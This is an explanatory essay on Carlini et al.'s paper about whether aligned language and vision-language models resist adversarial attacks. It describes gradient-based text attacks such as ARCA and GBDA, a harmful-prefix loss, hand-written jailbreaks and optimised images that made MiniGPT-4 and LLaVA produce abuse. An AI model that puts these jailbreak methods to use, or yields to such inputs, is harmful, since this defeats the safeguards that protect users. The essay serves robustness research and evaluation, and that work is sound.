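# "Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?": Carlini et al. on text and image attacks against aligned models

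## What it means for a model to be adversarially aligned

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), by Carlini, Nasr and nine colleagues at Google DeepMind, Stanford, the University of Washington and ETH Zurich, examines whether chatbots trained to be helpful and harmless stay harmless when someone uses an algorithm to search for inputs that make them misbehave. The models that take images as well as text did not. Altered images made every one the researchers tried produce toxic text. For models that take only text, they left the question open. Existing automated attacks mostly failed, but they also missed inputs that the researchers knew would work, so their failure was weak evidence that the models were robust. The researchers conjectured that a better attack would succeed.

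Carlini and colleagues posted the first version on 26 June 2023 and a revision on 6 May 2024. In between, the paper appeared at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. The conference's entry lists nine authors and omits Anas Awadalla and Katherine Lee.

### Aligned models and adversarial examples

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network can do arithmetic on. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. It outputs one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

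A base model is a model trained only on internet text. It tends to continue a user's text instead of answering it, and it reproduces the profanity and bias of its training data. Developers therefore tune it further. Instruction tuning trains the model on tasks that come with written instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of the model's outputs and train the model towards the outputs they prefer. Carlini and colleagues call a model "aligned" if it has gone through this kind of tuning. This is narrower than the word's use elsewhere in AI safety, where it covers the goals of a system as a whole.

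An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised to make a neural network behave in a way its makers did not want. Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* shows a photograph of a tabby cat, which a classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels that people can hardly see, the same classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error, on fixed data. An attack uses the same method to adjust the input while keeping the weights fixed. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient, which gives, for each number in the input, how the loss would change if that number moved slightly. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, and an attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues assume this access for their own attacks.

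Work on image classifiers usually required the attacker's change to be small, because if a photograph of a cat is altered until it shows guacamole, a classifier that labels it guacamole is correct. Attacks on chatbots do not need this restriction, since abusive output is unwelcome whatever the user typed before it. Carlini et al. therefore do not require the attacker's text to resemble any other text or to make sense.

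### Average cases and worst cases

Adversarial alignment is the degree to which an aligned model stays aligned on worst-case inputs. A developer who asks a chatbot ten thousand ordinary questions and finds three bad replies has measured its average-case behavior instead. A model may behave well on every question anyone has thought to ask and still have inputs that make it abusive.

People had already found some adversarial inputs by hand. Early users of ChatGPT told it that they were researchers who needed examples of what a language model should not say, and it produced them. Such jailbreaks show that a model can behave badly in the worst case, but they depend on the ingenuity of whoever writes them, and Carlini and colleagues write that they have been hard to study scientifically. Researchers can instead run an optimisation algorithm against many models and targets and count how often it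 succeeds.

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for studying worst cases. First, real attackers exist, such as people trying to get material past a content filter or a malware detector. Second, an attack measures how badly a system can behave, whether or not anyone would carry it out. Engineers may want to know what a self-driving car does in the most hostile conditions, even if they don't think anyone is trying to crash it. Carlini and colleagues place their work mostly under the second reason, since they looked for any valid input that worked and had no particular attacker in mind.

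Carlini later sharpened this second reason in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He argued that if an adversary tries to make something happen and cannot, it will not happen by chance either, because the adversary could have chosen any input that might occur at random. If he is right, someone who worries about a model learning to deceive its users without any attacker still has reason to care about attacks.

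I think the inference is right as far as it goes, but its premise is very demanding.

Adversarial alignment requires that no adversary can succeed, but an experiment can show only that the adversaries it tested failed. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker who may write thirty of them has about 10^135 strings to choose from. One bad string is enough for a worst-case failure, even if ordinary users could type for centuries without entering it. A successful attack therefore shows that a model is not adversarially aligned, but not how often it would misbehave by accident.

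### The attacker's goal

Carlini and colleagues define an input X as a successful attack if isToxic(Gen(X)) is true, where Gen(X) is the text the model generates from X and isToxic is a function that returns true or false for any text. They chose toxicity over, for example, dangerous instructions or leaked private data because a program can check for it, at least roughly. Their program counts a reply as toxic if a target chosen for the attack, such as a curse word, appears anywhere in it. They call this definition "extremely simplistic".

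Carlini et al. also set the temperature, which governs how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0. The model then always picks the most probable token and gives the same reply to the same input. For a model that samples at random, they suggest requiring instead that the probability of a toxic reply exceed some threshold ε. An input that looks safe at temperature 0 may still make a chatbot that samples swear once in ten thousand replies.

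A chat application adds text on both sides of the user's message, X. The text before it, P_pre, contains the earlier conversation and a marker that opens the user's turn. The text after it, P_post, is a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model receives all three joined end to end, but the attacker writes only X. P_post makes the attack harder because the model begins a new turn after it, rather than continuing the attacker's text. Erik Jones and colleagues, who published one of the text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tested, had let the attacker write the tokens directly before the model's continuation, so the attacker could start a sentence for the model to finish.

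The formula covers both a malicious user who writes X and a third party who plants X in an email, knowing that somebody's AI assistant will read it.

### Why the attacks aim at the first words

An optimiser can do little with isToxic, which returns the same "false" for a near miss as for a hopeless attempt. There is also no single reply to aim at, since countless replies would count as toxic, and checking a long one means generating it token by token. The usual way round both problems is to fix a short harmful opening t, the harmful prefix, and look for the X that makes it most probable. The attacker minimises the loss

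L(X) = −log p(t | P_pre, X, P_post),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to t as the start of its reply. If t has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, once the first is in place, 0.1, then p is 0.05 and the loss is about 3.0. As p approaches 1 the loss approaches 0. Because the attacker knows t in advance, the model can score all its tokens in a single pass.

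A low loss does not always mean a successful attack. At temperature 0, the attack is certain to succeed if the loss is below about 0.69, because p is then above one half and each token of t must be more probable than all the alternatives combined. Above that value, the attack may still fail because a token from a polite reply can remain slightly more probable than the target token.

Carlini has explained the choice of a prefix in two ways. Carlini (2023), in the slides *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, called the method the "affirmative response attack" and showed a user asking for an insult, with "OK" as the target. Cakar, in *CS 2881r Week 3*, a student's notes on a guest lecture that Carlini gave at Harvard, records the reasoning that a model that has said "Okay" is very unlikely to go on with "just kidding". The 2024 revision of the paper by Carlini and colleagues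 gives a different reason. If the reply opens with a listed word, the whole reply contains that word, so isToxic is true whatever comes next. The authors add that targeting the prefix may make the attack slightly harder, since steering a model towards toxicity over several sentences could be easier than getting it in the first token.

An output that begins with a harmful prefix necessarily contains harm, but a prefix such as "OK" is not harmful in itself. With a target like that, the attack depends on the model continuing as it began, which models do not always do. Cakar reports an attack on Google's chatbot Bard whose optimised text happened to include an instruction to write the opposite afterwards. Bard produced the harmful content and then wrote that it was kidding. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini counts the prefix loss among the "hacks" that sometimes work,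 and warns that the loss cannot rule out some other way of getting the model to answer.

### Cases that strain the definition

Some replies from Vicuna, the aligned text model in the experiments, were awkward to classify because they combined abuse with a disclaimer. In one, it swore at the user, added "I'm kidding, of course", and explained that it was programmed to be polite. In another, it followed an abusive message with a note that such language was inappropriate. Both count as toxic, though Carlini and colleagues found fewer than ten such cases among the outputs they read. Counting them favours the attacker, so it cannot explain why the text attacks did badly.

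Whether such a reply is a real failure depends on the type of harm. A swear word does its harm as soon as it appears, but a model that promises to explain bomb-making and then declines has revealed nothing dangerous. The text search is therefore defensible for swearing but would be a poor test for dangerous instructions. It also misses harmful text that contains no listed word, such as a polite plan for getting away with murder. The formula also doesn't exclude legitimate requests, such as a translator asking the chatbot to translate a passage that contains a slur.

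Base models often produce toxic text without any attack, so a toxic reply from one doesn't show whether alignment withstands attack. Carlini et al. point out in their ethics statement that every open aligned model descends from an open base model, so a person who wants harmful text can skip the attack and use the base model directly. The paper's experiments on GPT-2, an older model with neither chat training nor alignment, therefore measure the strength of the attacks.

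Carlini and colleagues describe Vicuna as a version of Meta's LLaMA model fine-tuned to prevent toxic output, but its makers claim less. According to LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), they fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, after filtering out some inappropriate or low-quality ones. They mention no training on human preferences, and they warn that they had not optimised the model enough to guarantee safety or limit toxicity. Vicuna got whatever harmlessness it had largely by imitating ChatGPT, and Carlini's own slides call it "an unintended ChatGPT surrogate".

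In their image experiments, Carlini et al. list two versions of Mini GPT-4, a model that accepts images and is built on Vicuna, and label one "Instruct" and the other "RLHF". The second label suggests training on human preferences, which the original Vicuna did not have, as far as its makers' account shows. Stability AI did tune Vicuna further with RLHF, on data that included 160,800 human labels about helpfulness and harmlessness, and called the result StableVicuna. If Carlini et al. attacked a model with that sort of training, there is less reason to worry that it was only lightly aligned. If they attacked the original, a successful attack shows that politeness learned second-hand can be broken, which is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. A failed attack on such a lightly aligned model would reflect worse on the attack.

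### Alignment and robustness as separate questions

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, trace difficulties of this kind to the concept itself. They define adversarial alignment as an aligned model's ability to keep to "its intended training objective despite input perturbations", and they object that research on it entangles two questions: whether a model's behaviour is good, and whether that behaviour is stable. For stability, or robustness, they give a general formula:

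δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x).

Here f is the model, x an ordinary input, C(x) the set of altered inputs available to the attacker, and d a distance between two outputs. The formula measures how far an attacker can move the model's output from what it would have been without the attack. Carlini and colleagues instead check only the reply to the attacked input. For example, a model that swears at everybody is robust, because its output barely changes under attack, but it fails isToxic every time.

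Schwinn and colleagues give copyright as an example. Some safety benchmarks count it as a failure when a model reproduces copyrighted text, although some developers never trained their models to avoid this. Those models then appear less robust because of a design choice. Schwinn and colleagues also distrust the common practice of having a second language model judge whether a reply is harmful, since the result depends on the judge, and companies may change a proprietary judge without notice.

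Schwinn and colleagues propose working on narrower problems, such as testing for slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general. By that standard, the crude word search that Carlini et al. used in 2023 looks rather better than they made it sound, because anyone can rerun it and get the same answer. Schwinn and colleagues also propose training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a hidden trigger, so that researchers know from the start that a successful input exists.

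Separating the two questions matters for judging danger as well as for measurement. The essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that an aligned system that attackers can exploit would not necessarily be dangerous. Its authors worry more about weaknesses in the helper models that developers use to align the main one, because a lack of robustness in those helpers can leave the main model misaligned.

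Schwinn and colleagues concede that narrow tests miss some failures. Image classifiers that withstood small pixel changes in the laboratory later failed when somebody altered the colours. People also found a jailbreak that automatic attacks had missed, which was to put the harmful request in the past tense. It was one of the simplest of recent years and worked on most leading models.

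## Why the failure of text attacks did not show robustness

An automatic attack that misses simple jailbreaks makes a model look safer than it is. Carlini and colleagues faced this problem in their first experiment. They ran two published text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, against three language models, and the attacks rarely worked on Vicuna, the only aligned one.

### How the two attacks search

Gradients are less useful for attacking text than for attacking images. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can't make a similarly small change to a word like "cat" because tokens are discrete. Following the gradient leads to an embedding that lies between tokens, which a chatbot user has no way to type.

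*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, which changes one token at a time. Testing every possible token at one position would take about 50,000 runs of GPT-2. ARCA instead uses gradients to estimate how well each candidate would do, runs the model on the few with the best estimates, and keeps the best one before moving to another position. Because a gradient is less accurate for tokens far from the one where it was computed, ARCA averages the gradients at several random tokens. A further refinement helps when the attack can choose the output as well as the prompt, but Carlini et al. fixed the output in advance, so it did not help them.

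*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, which works on all positions at once. For each position, GBDA stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary and feeds the model a blend of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. A small change in the probabilities makes a small change in the blend, so ordinary gradient descent works. GBDA then draws real tokens from the probabilities. These may fail even if the blend succeeded, so Guo and colleagues draw repeatedly until a sample works or they reach a limit.

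GBDA was designed to fool classifiers, and on one news-sorting task it cut a model's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. Any wrong category counted as a success there, whereas an attack on a chatbot has to make it produce one particular phrase. When Jones and colleagues tried to use GBDA to make GPT-2 produce specific three-token toxic phrases, it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

### The first experiment

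Carlini et al. took harmless conversations between a person and an assistant from the OpenAssistant dataset and cut them off after a few rounds. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's side. The targets were randomly selected toxic phrases, one to three tokens long, that Jones et al. had gathered from comments on online articles.

In the "distant" version, the attacker's tokens come before the user's question, so the whole question separates them from the reply. In the "nearby" version, they come after the question, and only the marker that opens the assistant's turn follows them.

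| Model | Alignment | ARCA, distant | ARCA, nearby | GBDA, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 67% ± 4% | 84% ± 3% | 16% ± 3% |
| LLaMA | None | 2% ± 1% | 61% ± 6% | 10% ± 1% |
| Vicuna | Instruction tuning | 6% ± 2% | 8% ± 2% | 1% ± 1% |

With distant tokens, GBDA succeeded 12% of the time on GPT-2 and 1% on LLaMA.

The results in the distant setting don't show that alignment caused the attacks' low success rates on Vicuna. ARCA succeeded 2% of the time on LLaMA, which had no alignment training, and 6% of the time on Vicuna. It could have failed on Vicuna for the same reason it failed on LLaMA.

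ARCA's success rate fell from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna, so something in Vicuna's tuning probably made the attack harder, though not necessarily its training to be polite. Carlini et al. describe their LLaMA as trained to chat, but their appendix links to the documentation for Meta's original LLaMA, which is a base model. A base model may treat the marker for the assistant's turn as ordinary text and continue whatever the attacker wrote. The appendix also links "Vicuna" to Stability AI's announcement of StableVicuna, so it is unclear which model they attacked. The difference in success rates could come from chat training, imitation of ChatGPT, RLHF or some mixture.

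Carlini et al. attribute the low scores to the attacker's loss of control over the last tokens before the reply. They add that the scores are unsurprising because ARCA had succeeded less than 40% of the time on GPT-2 even when Jones et al. let it write the whole prompt. This explanation fits the Vicuna results but not the GPT-2 results, where ARCA reached 67% and 84% in what should have been the harder setting. The experiments also differed in that Jones et al. allowed only two to eight tokens and did not let the prompt share any token with the target.

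### Telling a weak attack from a robust model

Carlini's slides give two possible reasons for the low scores: "The attack is bad" and "The alignment worked". To tell them apart, researchers can run the attack on a problem known to have a solution. If the attack fails there, the model's robustness cannot be the reason.

Jones et al. had already faced a version of this problem. Some toxic phrases may have no prompt of the allowed length that makes GPT-2 produce them, so they recalculated the success rates using only phrases for which at least one attack had found a prompt. On three-token phrases, ARCA then succeeded 58% of the time and GBDA 4%. But this correction also excludes any phrase that has a working prompt if every attack failed to find one.

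Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, avoided that gap by planting a solution. They replaced the last layer of an image classifier with one trained so that at least one permitted change to the image was certain to flip the answer. Then they ran the attack that each defence's inventors had originally used. The evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. In one case, the original attack found a planted solution only 4% of the time. After Zimmermann et al. fixed a mistake in the code and ran the attack for longer, it found one every time. It also cut the unmodified defence's accuracy under attack from about 60% to 1% or less.

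Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, searched for adversarial examples by brute force instead. They took a small slice of the possible changes to an image, checked points on a grid across it, and ran a gradient attack in the same slice. Against a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, the grid search broke 95% of the images that any of their methods could break, while one run of the gradient attack broke 63%. On an undefended model, the figures were 98% and 92%. They concluded that the defence made adversarial examples harder for gradients to find without making them rarer.

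### Building cases with known solutions

Carlini et al. adapted the brute-force method to text. They started with prompts rather than a target toxic word, because even brute force might never find a prompt that produced a chosen word. They put many different strings of tokens in front of a piece of text from Wikipedia and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. When there were too many possible strings to try, they sampled a million.

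Their example is the word "Barack". GPT-2 almost always follows it with "Obama", whatever comes before. But if the text before it is "The first name [", GPT-2 will probably close the bracket instead. In this test case, the attacker has to find tokens to place before "Barack" that make GPT-2 produce "]" after it. Any string with this effect counts, so the attacker doesn't have to rediscover the original words.

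As in the chat setting, fixed text separates the attacker's tokens from the output. For each case, Carlini et al. chose the least likely continuation they had seen and fixed its prevalence at one in a million. They gave the attacker a budget of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, varied the length of the target, and averaged the results over the eight resulting sets of cases.

Even if only one string in a million solves a case, many solutions exist. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token strings, and around 2,500 of them would be solutions at that rate. The true number may be lower, since a continuation that appeared once in a million tries could be rarer than that.

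Carlini et al. also gave the attacks more tokens than the original solution had used. With a factor of five, for instance, a 10-token case became a 50-token one. The pass rates were:

| Attacker's tokens | ARCA | GBDA | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 11.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% | 100% |

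Brute force scores 100% because Carlini et al. kept only cases that it had already solved. It would do worse on a target chosen in advance. If one in a million random strings solved a case, a new sample of a million strings would contain a solution about 63% of the time.

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend instead comparing an attack with a random search that runs the model about as often. If ARCA ran GPT-2 10,000 times per case, a random search of that size would succeed about 1% of the time, and ARCA's 11% would be well above chance. Carlini et al. don't report this comparison. ARCA may therefore be much better than guessing and still miss most of the solutions that exist.

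### What the test supports

The test supports the claim that ARCA and GBDA were weak, but it does not show that anyone could make an aligned text model produce toxic output. Every case used GPT-2, which is unaligned, and targeted harmless tokens such as a closing bracket.

The paper's abstract states that "we can find adversarial inputs with brute force" where current attacks fail. Because this directly follows a discussion of attacks on aligned text models, a reader could easily misread it to mean that brute force had broken Vicuna.

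Carlini et al. explain that they used only GPT-2 because brute force takes so much computation. (Carlini's slides also chart pass rates for LLaMA and Vicuna, but the paper reports none.) They argue that GPT-2 is easier to attack, so an attack that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on an aligned model. In the first experiment, ARCA did far better on GPT-2 than on Vicuna, which supports the premise. The conclusion is also reasonable, but it is a prediction about the attacks and gives no reason to think that toxic prompts exist for Vicuna.

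A test can also be so hard that it underrates a good attack, as Zimmermann et al. warn. They keep the tested model as close as possible to the defended one because an attack's strength also depends on its target. The constructed cases were evidently harder than the task that mattered, since ARCA solved 11% of them on GPT-2 but got toxic phrases from the same model 67% or 84% of the time.

How much we can learn about Vicuna from a failed attack depends on which of these rates applies. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that some prompt makes Vicuna produce a given phrase. If ARCA finds existing solutions 11% of the time, one failed run should lower their estimate to about 47%. The estimate should fall to about 25% if ARCA finds them 67% of the time.

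For distant tokens, the lower rate looks closer to the truth, because ARCA almost never succeeded even on LLaMA, which nobody had trained to resist it. For nearby tokens, ARCA succeeded on LLaMA more often than not, so its failure on Vicuna is better evidence that the tuning had an effect. But the tuning may have only made the toxic prompts harder to find using gradients, as k-Winners-Take-All did with adversarial images. Checking this would require test cases with known solutions on Vicuna itself.

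### The evaluation problem after 2023

Researchers who tested image classifiers had simpler ways to catch a bad evaluation. As Schwinn and colleagues describe, they could check that an attack did better with more computing power, and that it always succeeded when it could change the image without limit. An attacker with that much freedom can swap in a different picture, so if the attack still failed, something was wrong with the experiment.

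The second check does not work for chatbots. The attacker may already type anything, and automatic attacks still fail without a lot of manual work, so a failure is no longer evidence of a mistake. A check like the first one is still possible, but it proves little. ARCA improved steadily as Carlini et al. gave it more tokens, but it still failed in more than two thirds of the cases.

Schwinn et al. add that automatic attacks, including GCG, a stronger method from July 2023, usually succeed well under 100% of the time, even on undefended language models. Handwritten jailbreaks do better. Another group came close to 100% by combining handwritten prompts with optimisation, which suggests that the automatic attacks had been missing prompts that work. With Schwinn et al.'s hidden-key test, researchers would not have to extrapolate from GPT-2 to other models, though a planted trigger could be easier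 or harder to find than a weakness that arises in ordinary training.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, are gloomier. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also worked on the 2023 paper. They argue that language models have made the field's problems harder in three respects:

- **Defining them.** "Harmful" has no formal definition, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type.
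- **Solving them.** Searching over text is so inefficient that it comes close to random search, and defenders cannot train against strong attacks that they have no automatic way to produce.
- **Evaluating them.** Researchers rely on other language models to judge harm, and companies change their products without notice.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true in general, but reply that the progress may be mostly in average cases, and that nobody can measure the worst case without reliable attacks. They also consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image recognition errors, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. For scientific work, they recommend small, formally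 defined problems, and the "Barack" cases fit that description well.

Measurement errors can also make attacks look more successful than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of language-model judges with 6,642 labels that people had verified. The judges often did little better than chance, and the reported success of many attacks was partly due to the judges' mistakes. The word search that Carlini et al. used can overstate success too. It counted cases where Vicuna swore and then took it back, though they noticed few of these. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that small datasets and inconsistent methods can also make it impossible to compare attacks fairly. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a shared set of testing tools, reports that published implementations often contain bugs.

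Nasr and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers still typically tested defences with weak attacks, either fixed lists of harmful prompts or optimisers that did not take the defence into account.

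## How altered images made the models produce toxic text

The text attacks had limited success partly because tokens are discrete. Images mostly don't have this problem. When Carlini and colleagues attacked three open vision-language models by altering an image instead of the text, every attack succeeded.

### From pixels to a reply

A vision-language model is a language model with extra parts that let it accept images. An image encoder, which is a network already trained on pictures, turns the image into lists of numbers that describe its contents. The language model can't use these lists directly, so a smaller component, the projection, converts them into embeddings of the same length as those for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced the model LLaVA, gives the conversion as

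H = W · g(X),

where X is the image, g the encoder and W a matrix of trained weights, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) sets out. H is a sequence of soft tokens, embeddings that need not match any word in the vocabulary. The language model processes them together with the embeddings of the user's text and writes its reply one token at a time, as usual.

Each step from the pixels to the probability of the first reply tokens is differentiable. An attacker who wants a particular toxic opening can therefore compute the gradient of its probability back through the language model to the soft tokens, then through the projection and the encoder to the pixels.

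The same gradient calculation is not much use for text, because a slightly changed embedding matches no token. Pixels are also discrete, since an ordinary image file stores 256 levels for each colour value, but neighbouring levels are close enough for the gradient to remain a good guide.

A toy calculation, not from the paper, shows how tiny changes add up. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number is between 0 and 1, and a model computes a score by multiplying each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Someone who knows the weights can change every number by 0.002 in the direction that raises the score. Each change adds only 0.00002, but together they add about 3. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the model picks some token, those odds rise about twentyfold. The ℓ2 distortion,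 the square root of the summed squared changes, is only about 0.78. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by less than 0.01. Real networks are far more complicated, but they also combine many inputs, and an attacker can use the gradient to find which way to change each one.

### Three designs

The three models differ in how they connect the encoder to the language model and in which weights their makers froze, or kept unchanged during training.

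| Model | Language model | Connection to the image encoder | What the makers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna | A module called a Q-Former, then a linear projection | The linear projection |
| LLaVA | Vicuna | A linear projection | The projection first, then the projection and Vicuna together |
| LLaMA Adapter | LLaMA | Visual tokens fed into the early layers | About 14 million parameters, most of LLaMA staying frozen |

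Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *MiniGPT-4* that they trained the projection for about ten hours on some five million pairs of images and captions, and then for seven minutes on about 3,500 more detailed descriptions. Carlini and colleagues write that the model's makers also fine-tuned part of the Q-Former. This discrepancy doesn't affect the attack, because gradients pass through frozen parts as easily as through trained ones.

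LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages, according to *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of tutorial notes. They first trained only the projection, on image captioning, and then updated the language model, Vicuna, as well. An attack on LLaVA therefore tests a modified Vicuna, which may have become less polite during that training. MiniGPT-4 doesn't have this problem because its Vicuna kept the weights it had as a text model, but nobody had trained that Vicuna to stay polite when part of its input was an image.

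LLaMA Adapter differs from the other models. In *LLaMA-Adapter V2*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2023) started with LLaMA, a base model, and taught it to follow instructions using 52,000 written examples. They trained its normalisation layers and added a small adjustable bias and scale to each linear layer. Visual information had tended to weaken the effect of the instruction training when both entered at the same layers, so they fed the image into the early layers and the learned instruction prompts into the last ones. The model is "aligned" in Carlini et al.'s broad sense because it went through instruction tuning, but it is weak evidence about models that developers have trained hard to decline harmful requests.

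### The experiment

Carlini and colleagues used these smaller open models because the image features of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were not yet available to the public in mid-2023. They took their toxic phrases and opening conversations from the same collections as in the text experiment. Each attack began with an image of random noise, which they altered using projected gradient descent. This standard method repeatedly changes the image in the direction that reduces the loss, and pulls it back if it has moved beyond a permitted distance from where it started. They set that distance high enough that the changes were effectively unlimited. Each attack stopped when it succeeded or after 500 steps.

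| Model | Attack success rate | Mean ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 ± 0.36 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Instruct) | 100% | 2.51 ± 1.45 |
| MiniGPT-4 (RLHF) | 100% | 2.71 ± 2.12 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 ± 0.17 |

The contrast with text is stark. ARCA had managed 8% at best on Vicuna.

The mean distortions don't support the claim by Carlini et al. that LLaVA is "10× more vulnerable than the others", a factor they repeat in their conclusion. LLaMA Adapter's mean is about 4.5 times LLaVA's, and the means for the two MiniGPT-4 versions are about three times LLaVA's. The factor of ten may have come from squaring the distortions, which would give ratios of roughly 9 and 10 for MiniGPT-4, but it would also give 21 for LLaMA Adapter. Carlini et al. also report "minimal variation" in distortion across prompts. The figures for LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter fit that description, but for the RLHF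 version of MiniGPT-4, the reported spread is more than three quarters of the mean.

The size of these changes is also hard to judge because the paper does not state its pixel scale. The method section says the starting pixels were uniformly random, but the appendix labels the starting images as draws from a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit. If the values ran from 0 to 1 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, LLaVA's mean distortion of 0.86 would come to about 0.002 per colour value when spread evenly. That is roughly half the gap between neighbouring levels in an ordinary image file, so saving the picture might undo some of the attack. On another scale, 0.86 could be a relatively larger or smaller change. If the three models used different scales, comparing their distortions would reveal little about which is the most fragile.

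### What the replies looked like

The appendix pairs the models' replies to unaltered and altered images. When asked for a "vile letter" to a neighbour, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA each wrote a civil complaint about noise if shown an image of random noise, and abuse if shown the altered version. MiniGPT-4 normally declined to explain how to kill a neighbour and escape punishment, and suggested mediation and crisis lines. With the altered image it complied, though Carlini and colleagues call its advice "rather poor" and attribute this to the model's limited ability.

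In a third test, the user only asked for a description of a painting of a woman. When the image was altered, both models insulted her. This example is the most troubling of the three because the user had asked for nothing unpleasant. MiniGPT-4 also described a green hood, a basket of apples and a forest instead of a black dress and a mountain view, which suggests that the attack impaired its ability to recognize what the picture showed.

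Only these examples show longer harmful replies, and there are few of them. The attack aimed for a listed phrase and counted as successful if that phrase appeared, so the 100% figure shows only that the attacker could control a few words. The paper also doesn't report how many attempts that figure is based on.

The attacks put no limit on how much the image could change, which matters little when the attacker is the user. It matters more when a third party wants to hide an attack in an innocent photograph, and starting from noise doesn't test that case. The attacks also require the model's weights, which is a more serious restriction, and Carlini et al. acknowledged that the attacks would not apply directly to GPT-4.

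### One image for many requests

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023), posted shortly before Carlini et al.'s paper, describes a similar attack and fills several of these gaps. Qi and colleagues looked for a single image that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests. They optimised the image for 5,000 steps to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, starting either from noise, with no limit on the changes, or from a photograph of a panda, with strict limits. Under the tightest limit, each colour value could change by at most 16/255, or about 6% of its range.

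They then gave MiniGPT-4 the image together with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies to each, and judged by hand whether the model had complied.

| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Panda, tightest limit | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Altered image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
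| Altered text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The attack worked well beyond the 66 sentences it used, none of which concerned crime or disinformation. It also worked when it started from an ordinary photograph, so the success that Carlini et al. had did not depend on starting with noise. But the first row shows that MiniGPT-4 complied with half the requests about violence and crime without any attack, which makes it hard to call the model aligned.

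Qi and colleagues partly answered this by attacking a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF and examples of hostile prompts. They tested it on 1,225 text openings chosen to provoke toxic continuations. The more thorough alignment lowered the share of outputs flagged by an automatic classifier to 9.2% without an attack, but the attack raised it to 52.3%.

The last row of the table shows a text attack of 32 tokens, which take up as many positions as an image does in MiniGPT-4. The text attack used about twelve times as much computation as the image attack and did worse in every category, even reducing compliance with requests about violence. Qi et al. cautioned that better search methods might narrow the gap.

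They also tried a defence called DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then uses an image generator to clean it up. It usually reduced toxicity to about the level produced by an ordinary image, although some of the more lightly altered panda images kept part of their effect.

### Whether the images work on other models

Most attackers do not have the weights of the model they want to attack, so they would have to make an image using a model they do have and hope that it also works on the target. Qi et al. found some transfer among their three models. For instance, an image made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from the LLaMA-2 version of LLaVA from 9.2% to 17.9%, while an image made for that version of LLaVA raised it to 52.3%.

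Later in 2023, Tu, Cui and colleagues evaluated 21 vision-language models in *How Many Are in This Image?* and concluded that altering the image alone was not a universal way to get toxic replies. Their result isn't directly comparable to the 100% success rate, because they made the images on a few models and also tried them on others. Many of their failures occurred when an image made on one model didn't work on another. They found it much easier to make models describe things that were not in the picture than to get toxic replies.

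Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image attacks transfer between models on a much larger scale, with more than 40 open models. They looked for more than toxic words, and had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, score how harmful and how useful each reply would be to someone with bad intentions. An image optimised against a model always worked on that model, usually within 500 steps, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training. This strongly supports Carlini et al.'s white-box result on a wider range of models and with a more demanding measure.

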